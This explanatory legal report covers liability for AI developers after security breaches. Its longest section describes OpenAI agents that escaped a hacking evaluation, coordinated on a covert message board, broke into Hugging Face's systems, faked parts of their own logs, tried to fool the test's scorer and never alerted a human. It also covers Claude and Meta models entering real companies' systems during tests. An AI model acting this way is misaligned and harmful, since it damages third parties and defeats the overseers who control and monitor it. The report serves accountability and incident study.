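# Holding AI developers to account after a security breach: negligence, executive liability and internal warnings

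## Kinds of security breach at AI developers and the law that applies

A security breach is unauthorised access to computer systems or data. At an AI developer, a company that builds and trains AI models, that data may include model weights, the numerical values produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Like other companies, developers also hold payroll files, customer records and trade secrets, and courts have long dealt with breaches involving these. A newer kind of breach involves the AI agents that developers build, which are systems that take actions such as running code or using the internet with little human direction. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. A developer can therefore be either the victim or the source of a breach. In both cases the legal question is whether the company, or somebody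 who runs it, was at fault.

Most of the law on this question is American, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Judges in each US state have developed negligence law case by case, and Congress and the state legislatures have added statutes on hacking, consumer protection and, recently, AI. In the European Union, each member state has its own law of fault, and EU-wide rules also apply. The General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to compensation when unlawful handling of their personal data harms them, and lets regulators fine the company responsible.

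### Outsiders, insiders and a developer's own agents

The most familiar kind of breach is a break-in by an outsider. In early October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems while taking part in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Cathedral's researchers tried to break in for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then got in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, exposing contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but no source code or model weights.

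The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. Anthropic complains that Cathedral did not disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's reporting. The dispute matters in law because permission separates a paid security test from a break-in, and a tester who exceeds the programme's terms may lose that permission. Anthropic's own care is also in question. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI startup Cognition, thought the episode showed a gap in Anthropic's handling of outside software suppliers and that the company could have done better. A customer wanting to blame Anthropic would start with that gap. Anthropic would answer that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that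 it shut off access the same day.

Employees can breach security without breaking in, because they already have access to the offices. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting oral communications. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

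Prosecutors have since made allegations that go beyond the charge. In a filing of 23 November they said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, dozens of them from meetings or conversations at OpenAI, along with a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* also reports that the engineer denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The day after the filing, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before the court. The trial date is 20 January, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors then asked the court to revoke the release, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release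 of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on 3 December.

The charge concerns eavesdropping, not computers, so the case is a borderline example of a "security breach" in the usual sense. It still shows how a developer can be the victim of an insider and also have to answer for its own security. OpenAI is the alleged victim, but a business partner whose secrets had leaked might ask why the room had no camera, and why (as the criminal complaint alleges) the engineer could linger near it half a dozen times in a month without authority to enter.

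In the remaining kind of breach, a developer's own model breaks into someone else's systems. AI companies test how well their models can hack, often in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped such a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

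The intrusions were unsophisticated. In one, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and the model attacked the real company and took credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security firm, whose credentials the model then used to extend its attack. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

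Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It also qualified the July report, which had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models because the models took the real internet for part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the July report had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations. It has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate. A claimant's lawyer would compare the two documents, because a fault in the models and a fault in the test environment point to different precautions that the company might have neglected.

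Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a flaw in a third party's service, and promised a full retrospective, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same environment problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, contrast this with OpenAI's case, in which an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. The difference is likely to matter in court, because a routine check would have found an open connection, while a developer can argue that nobody could have checked for an unknown flaw.

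### Who can bring a case

The organisation whose systems the intruder entered is the obvious claimant, since it pays for the investigation and repairs, but it may prefer not to sue. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI. Others can sue even if the organisation doesn't. The Indian Express lists its workers, customers whose personal data the breach exposed, and shareholders whose investment lost value. All three kinds of breach can affect these groups, but the defendant varies. After an outside break-in, customers might sue the developer for failing to protect their records properly. After an intrusion by the developer's agents, people with records in the third party's database might sue the developer, the third party, or both.

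One incident can also produce a chain of claims. An expert consulted by The Indian Express compared it to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product, after which the shop pursues the manufacturer. In the Meta case, the company whose systems were entered would sue Meta, which would then pursue Irregular. A business is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it is liable for its own, for instance if it never checked the contractor's work. That gives Meta a reason to stress that the misconfiguration was Irregular's. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That statement describes how the company runs its reviews and does not oblige it to pay anyone.

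Public authorities have separate powers. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and US authorities have already brought cases against companies for allegedly misrepresenting their security before a breach. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue on the public's behalf under state law. By early August, a group of Republican attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. Such a request is a common first step in an investigation and does not commit them to suing.

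Only a prosecutor can bring criminal charges, and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt but can ask for a prison sentence. A civil claimant normally has to show that its case is more likely true than not, and usually wants money or an order to change some practice.

### From carelessness to intent

Private claims over breaches by AI agents will most likely rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Keith (2026), reporting in *Panel* on a discussion of rogue agents at the Congressional Internet Caucus, gives the usual four elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. Suppose a café mops its floor at lunchtime without putting up a sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The café owed its customers reasonable care (duty), and its failure to put up a sign (breach)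 caused the fall (causation) that broke the customer's wrist (injury). If the customer had tripped over a loose shoelace instead, the claim would fail because the missing sign did not cause the fall.

Some elements of negligence would be easier to prove than others in Anthropic's incidents. On breach of duty, Anthropic itself wrote that checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs during them could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time to notice. Duty is more open to argument, because the organisations whose systems were entered had no contract or other relationship with Anthropic. A court would ask, among other things, whether harm to them was foreseeable, and each new disclosure makes it harder for a developer to deny this. Loss depends on the victim. A company that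 had to rebuild its systems can show what it spent, while a person whose record was in a copied table may have no comparable loss.

Recklessness is worse than negligence and means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. A driver who glances at the radio and drifts out of lane is negligent, while one who speeds past a school knowing that children are crossing is reckless. The distinction can affect how much a defendant owes, since American courts can add punitive damages for sufficiently bad conduct. Anthropic's September assessment also uses the word, to describe a tendency in the models to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Legal recklessness depends on the state of mind of a person or a company, so a reckless model does not by itself make its developer reckless. However, a developer that knew of the tendency and ran the tests anyway, without checking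 the connection, would be in a weaker position.

Intent is the highest level of fault, as when a driver steers at a pedestrian on purpose. Much criminal law requires it, though some statutes accept recklessness. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, but law firms that examined the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures found no court decision on how to establish it when a program rather than a human causes the intrusion. Participants in the Caucus discussion warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent did something unlawful.

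Two further doctrines can make a company pay without proof that it was careless. Under strict liability, a person who keeps a tiger must compensate a neighbour it mauls, however good the cage. An opinion article on the legal commentary website Mondaq argues that courts should treat the testing of advanced AI the same way, as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. It relies on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, which lists six factors, including how great the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, and how common the activity is. The article presents these as elements that a claimant must prove, but the Restatement treats them as factors for a judge to weigh. The reasonable-care factor weakens the argument in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, because by the companies' own accounts a correct network setting would have kept the models off the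 internet. The argument is stronger where an agent finds its own way out of a test that its developer had tried to seal.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A pizzeria is liable if its driver knocks down a cyclist on a delivery, but probably not if the driver had borrowed the van for a weekend trip. An employer would probably not be liable for an employee who bugged a conference room for private reasons either. The doctrine fits AI agents poorly because employment and agency law developed around human beings, so claimants focus on the developer's own decisions about testing, isolation and monitoring. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the Caucus panel that lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." A California statute in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars the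 defence that the AI acted on its own, but a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

### Companies, executives and the stages of a case

"Your company" in Rieke's remark means the corporation itself, a legal person separate from those who own and run it. It signs contracts and faces lawsuits in its own name, and it pays damages from its own funds. The head of a restaurant chain does not owe damages to poisoned diners simply because of the job title, but may well owe them after personally ordering a kitchen to serve spoiled meat. Suing the leaders of an AI developer therefore requires evidence of what each of them knew, decided or ignored, which is usually harder to get than evidence that the company as a whole fell short. Blame does not pass upwards automatically either, so if a jury convicted the OpenAI engineer, that would prove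 nothing against OpenAI or its executives.

A civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out the claimant's allegations. These are untested at that point, and even a detailed and alarming complaint can be wrong. Criminal cases may also start with a complaint, usually an investigator's sworn statement. Many civil cases end in a settlement, an agreement to stop litigating in return for money or promises, commonly without any admission of fault. Both sides preferred those terms to the risk of a trial, so a settlement may have little to do with who was right. A judgment is the court's own decision, and it binds the parties unless a higher court overturns it.

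Judges make many interim rulings between the complaint and the judgment, and newspapers easily mistake these for final decisions. Judge Tse's remark about a spy story came in a bail decision and did not decide guilt. On 5 August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that agents from the AI company Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by covertly entering private Amazon customer accounts. That ruling is a prediction about one claim. It concerned agents acting for human users, so it did not decide how the law treats an agent that no user had sent.

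## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI itself, not a user, was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was testing how well its models could hack, and it did not connect the agents with the break-in until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, and no court has yet ruled on the merits. The evidence so far is therefore mostly the two companies' accounts, plus a short investigation by outside researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices.

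### The test and the missing safeguards

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each one, an agent has to obtain hidden text, or a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers can use, and on a research model that it did not plan to release. The agents had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI let them install software through an internal package server that could reach the internet.

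OpenAI ran the test without its usual classifiers, the filters that block customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this in its first public statement, on 21 July. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the models in commercial products. OpenAI later found that the commercial set-up could cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

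The test also lacked chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This gap is harder to justify than the missing classifiers, because a classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test, while a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm need not affect the score. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI concedes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI can answer that it improved those monitors after the attack, knowing what to look for, so the July versions might have done worse.

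### Signs of trouble in May and June

According to a technical report OpenAI also published on 26 August, the first problems began in the spring. On 12 May an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon used the server as a message board. On 26 May some agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

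On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weakness it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board at that point or see what it meant. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says some of the earlier signs "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its shorter post of the same day says they "should" have. A claimant's lawyer would quote the post, because "should" comes closer to admitting a lapse.

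### Intrusion, detection and disclosure

Within hours of the restart, agents found another way to the internet through the rebuilt server. On 9 July they took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the public, and used it as their base. The next day one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. Early on 11 July the agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's handling of datasets to extract secrets from its servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

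Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

Some agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity there. The agents gained administrator control of a research cluster before OpenAI began stopping the test runs, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, which linked the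 two investigations. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Its alert did not help end the attack on Hugging Face, which was already over when the tool flagged the activity.

The first announcement was brief. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The August report runs to 37 pages but omits the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

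Published figures for the length of the attack differ mainly because they cover different periods. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers 9 to 13 July and includes the time the agents spent preparing on other companies' systems. The "two and a half days" in many news reports is the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face. About 58 hours passed between the first successful extraction of secrets, early on Saturday 11 July, and the last action in the timeline.

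The action counts are also consistent. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events and later about 17,600 recovered actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The figure of 70,000 that also circulates is the number of messages and files that agents sent to each other on OpenAI's server.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

That last figure comes from two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model.

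The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Many tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the agents whose reasoning the researchers examined seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI tool sorted the agents by motive, and the researchers did not have time to check the results closely.

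OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. In July, OpenAI said the models were looking for test solutions. Its August post still calls that search a primary driver, though it also describes the attempts to outwit the scorer. Which explanation is right matters little for fault, since no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face in either case. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. That helps OpenAI against a claim that it intended the intrusion, but it also shows how little the instructions restrained the agents.

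Agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons, but most carried on. Between three and six considered alerting a human and none did, so a company relying on its agents to report each other would have learned nothing from them.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from the report, though the researchers said the report notes any redaction that hid something important to their conclusions. The researchers took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Because the records were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. For a court, the largest gap is that OpenAI and the researchers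 had agreed not to cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The report is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI was careless, though it is good evidence of what the agents did.

### The 80 reported incidents

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office, according to the state's complaint, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the suit. The complaint's examples include agents that reached the internet during a test or misused shared software. The public record does not yet show how many of the other 50 or more incidents affected anybody outside OpenAI.

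Some of the incidents in the complaint involved third parties, including RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint describes access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information. The state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so the company may dispute the legal meaning of some of these events rather than whether they happened.

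### Changes and responses since the attack

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model. It removed the package server from the research environment and began moving risky tests into more isolated systems. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August.

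The complaint disputes how well these measures work. It alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If that is right and the alert was in the most severe category, OpenAI missed its 30-minute limit weeks after announcing it.

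OpenAI's general answer to the suit, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported, is that it is being singled out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed partly support this, but neither has reported anything like 700 agents attacking a single target. OpenAI also says it has cooperated with the attorney general, while the state accuses it of stonewalling.

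Hugging Face has been friendlier. In the announcement of 21 July, Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. He later said he has no plans to sue. That statement does not waive the right to sue, but a lawsuit would also raise questions about Hugging Face's own security. The agents got in through flaws in its software over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

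### Status of the main facts

| Fact | Status | Source and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Admitted by OpenAI | Hugging Face's own investigation agrees |
| OpenAI ran the test without classifiers or chain-of-thought monitors | Admitted by OpenAI | OpenAI says it left the classifiers off to measure full ability |
| Staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May | Admitted by OpenAI | OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents in July did not know of the message board |
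| On-call staff advised on 27 June that the run need not stop | Admitted by OpenAI | OpenAI has not named the staff |
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Found by an outside investigator | Wijk and colleagues, from records that OpenAI supplied |
| Most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Found by an outside investigator | Wijk and colleagues, relying on AI analysis |
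| The agents opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face | Found by an outside investigator | Hugging Face, which is also the victim |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Alleged only | The state attributes the figure to OpenAI |
| Agents accessed non-public Australian government data in June | Alleged only | The state's complaint |
| OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing | Alleged only | The state's complaint |
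| The exact wording of the agents' instructions | Unknown | Wijk and colleagues describe only the gist |
| Which executives, if any, knew of the signs in May and June | Unknown | OpenAI was still reviewing its response in August |

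## Reporting the breach and preserving the evidence

The agents' exact instructions, and the names of the managers who knew about the signs of trouble in May and June, are in OpenAI's records. Outsiders can learn what such records contain if the law requires the company to report, if a regulator or claimant demands them, or if the company publishes them. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face attack, but a California official said that the state's AI law had not required the company to report it.

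### What a developer must report

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) notes that no federal law makes AI companies report dangerous incidents. They must still follow state laws, EU law and the rules for listed companies, each with its own trigger and deadline for reporting.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
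| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with the same definition of an incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred. The same 24-hour rule applies |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
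| EU code of practice, voluntary | Signatories report serious incidents under the Act | The AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| State data-breach laws (California's as the example) | Businesses tell people that an intruder has acquired their personal data | The people affected, plus the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days from discovery. The attorney general's copy follows within 15 days of the notices |
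| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Listed companies disclose material cybersecurity incidents | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |

All fifty states have data-breach laws, which require notice from the business that held the data, not from whoever broke in. After the July attack, that duty could fall only on Hugging Face or on customers who stored personal data there. It arose only if the five datasets that the agents opened contained the kinds of information the laws list, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

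The SEC rule also concerns danger to a company's own systems and data, so a listed developer whose agents damaged only other companies' systems might have nothing to file under it. An event like the one on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, would fall within the definition. If a listed company decided that a reasonable investor would think such an event important, it would have four days from that decision to file. It must decide without unreasonable delay, so it cannot extend the deadline by leaving the question open.

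The EU rules come closest to covering the July attack. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has refused to sign, sets a five-day reporting deadline for cyberattacks involving a model and for the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. OpenAI could still argue that it had no duty to report, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to property, and excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. Most of the agents involved ran on such a model, but the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the research exception would not cover the whole incident.

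### Does SB 53 cover the Hugging Face attack?

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Outsiders can't easily check whether a model passes that threshold, and the law requires California's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends new definitions, whether anyone other than the developer could verify them. Suppose, however, that both of OpenAI's models pass the threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

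One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury. No published account describes the agents taking a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. Because of the injury condition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until someone was injured or killed as a result.

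SB 53 also covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack fits both of these descriptions, but it is far below the threshold for harm, and neither company has reported damage near that scale. A claimant might argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part and that the clause requires only "harm". But on that reading almost any attack by an agent acting alone would be reportable, which is hard to reconcile with the billion-dollar threshold.

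Loss of control of a frontier model is also reportable, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. None of the 80 or so episodes in the state's complaint would be reportable under this clause unless somebody had been physically hurt.

The deception clause is the only one that does not require actual harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of specified software, not deception of OpenAI,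 and OpenAI had told the agents to keep to the specified flaw.

There is also evidence of deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents tried to fool what they believed was an automated scorer and faked parts of their own activity logs. Anyone arguing that the risk had increased could cite OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot". OpenAI could reply that it had removed the usual restraints to see the most its models could do, and that the deception grew out of the test. It could add that cheating on a benchmark, however elaborate, does not show a greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

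The state has not taken up the deception argument. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, when the public did not yet know about the message board. The office may have known more, but if it relied on OpenAI's short July statements, it had little reason to consider deception. It later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. No court has interpreted the definition.

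The injury conditions appear to come from a late compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Dangers that a company notices in time can also go unreported because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, a company need not report a specific and substantial danger to the public as such. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries need not mention a particular escape.

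Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts and recommend changes within two months, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Only the legislature can amend the statute, however. New York's version will not close the gap either, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same four kinds of incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's deadline is shorter than California's and starts earlier, once the developer could reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's starts at "discovery", and a developer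 can argue about when a puzzling alert became one.

A claimant would get little from the state about a report made under SB 53, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. A claimant would do better to ask a court to order the developer to produce its own copy.

### Preservation letters and subpoenas

American courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even if nobody has asked it to. Lawyers call the loss or destruction of such evidence spoliation. If a shop wipes its security video after learning that an injured customer has hired a lawyer, a judge may fine the shop or let the jury assume that the video would have hurt its case. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to make that assumption about lost electronic records only after finding that the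 company meant to keep them from the other side.

On 3 August 2026, fifteen attorneys general sent a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warning of sanctions for spoliation (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). The letter was not a court order, but it makes it very hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect litigation after that date. A court might decide that the duty to preserve evidence began earlier, on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators linked its agents to the break-in.

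The attorneys general listed eleven categories of material. Some concern the attack itself, including how OpenAI discovered it and what its internal reviews found. Others go back further, to any earlier intrusion by an OpenAI model and to notes in which agents explained how to escape the company's restrictions. Perhaps the most useful category for proving fault covers "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for testing, because it would include warnings from staff. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish employees who report wrongdoing and to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it can run them safely. The states could not force OpenAI to stop the tests by letter alone and would need a court order.

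The agents falsified some of their own logs, so an investigator needs records they could not alter, such as those Hugging Face kept. An expert may also want to rerun the test on the research model, which OpenAI had stopped using by 25 July. That is possible only if OpenAI keeps the model's weights, and the letter covers all material relating to that model.

A subpoena goes further than a letter because it is a legal demand to hand over material. State attorneys general can issue investigative subpoenas before they sue. A company may object that a demand is too broad or covers privileged documents, and the state can then ask a judge to enforce it. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. California followed at the end of September, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)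 describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, not just the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information. Less than seven weeks later, California sued the company and accused it of obstructing the state's inquiries. According to the complaint, in a passage that The Vanguard (2026) quotes from CyberScoop, OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts that the state considers self-serving, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the 80 or so incidents.

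OpenAI denies stonewalling. In a radio report, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe. OpenAI also points to its published technical report, the outside researchers' report and its notices to affected organisations. OpenAI's account and the state's could both be accurate, because a company chooses what to present in a briefing, while a subpoena covers the emails and alert records themselves. But companies often produce documents in stages over months, and seven weeks is a short time to conclude that a company is refusing. The correspondence between the two sides would show which description is fairer, but neither has published it.

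The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the parties settle early, much of that material may never become public.

### Forensic reports and privilege

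After a breach, a company usually hires outside specialists to work out how the intruder got in. Their report is often the clearest account of what the company did wrong, so claimants ask for it. Companies try to withhold it under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation.

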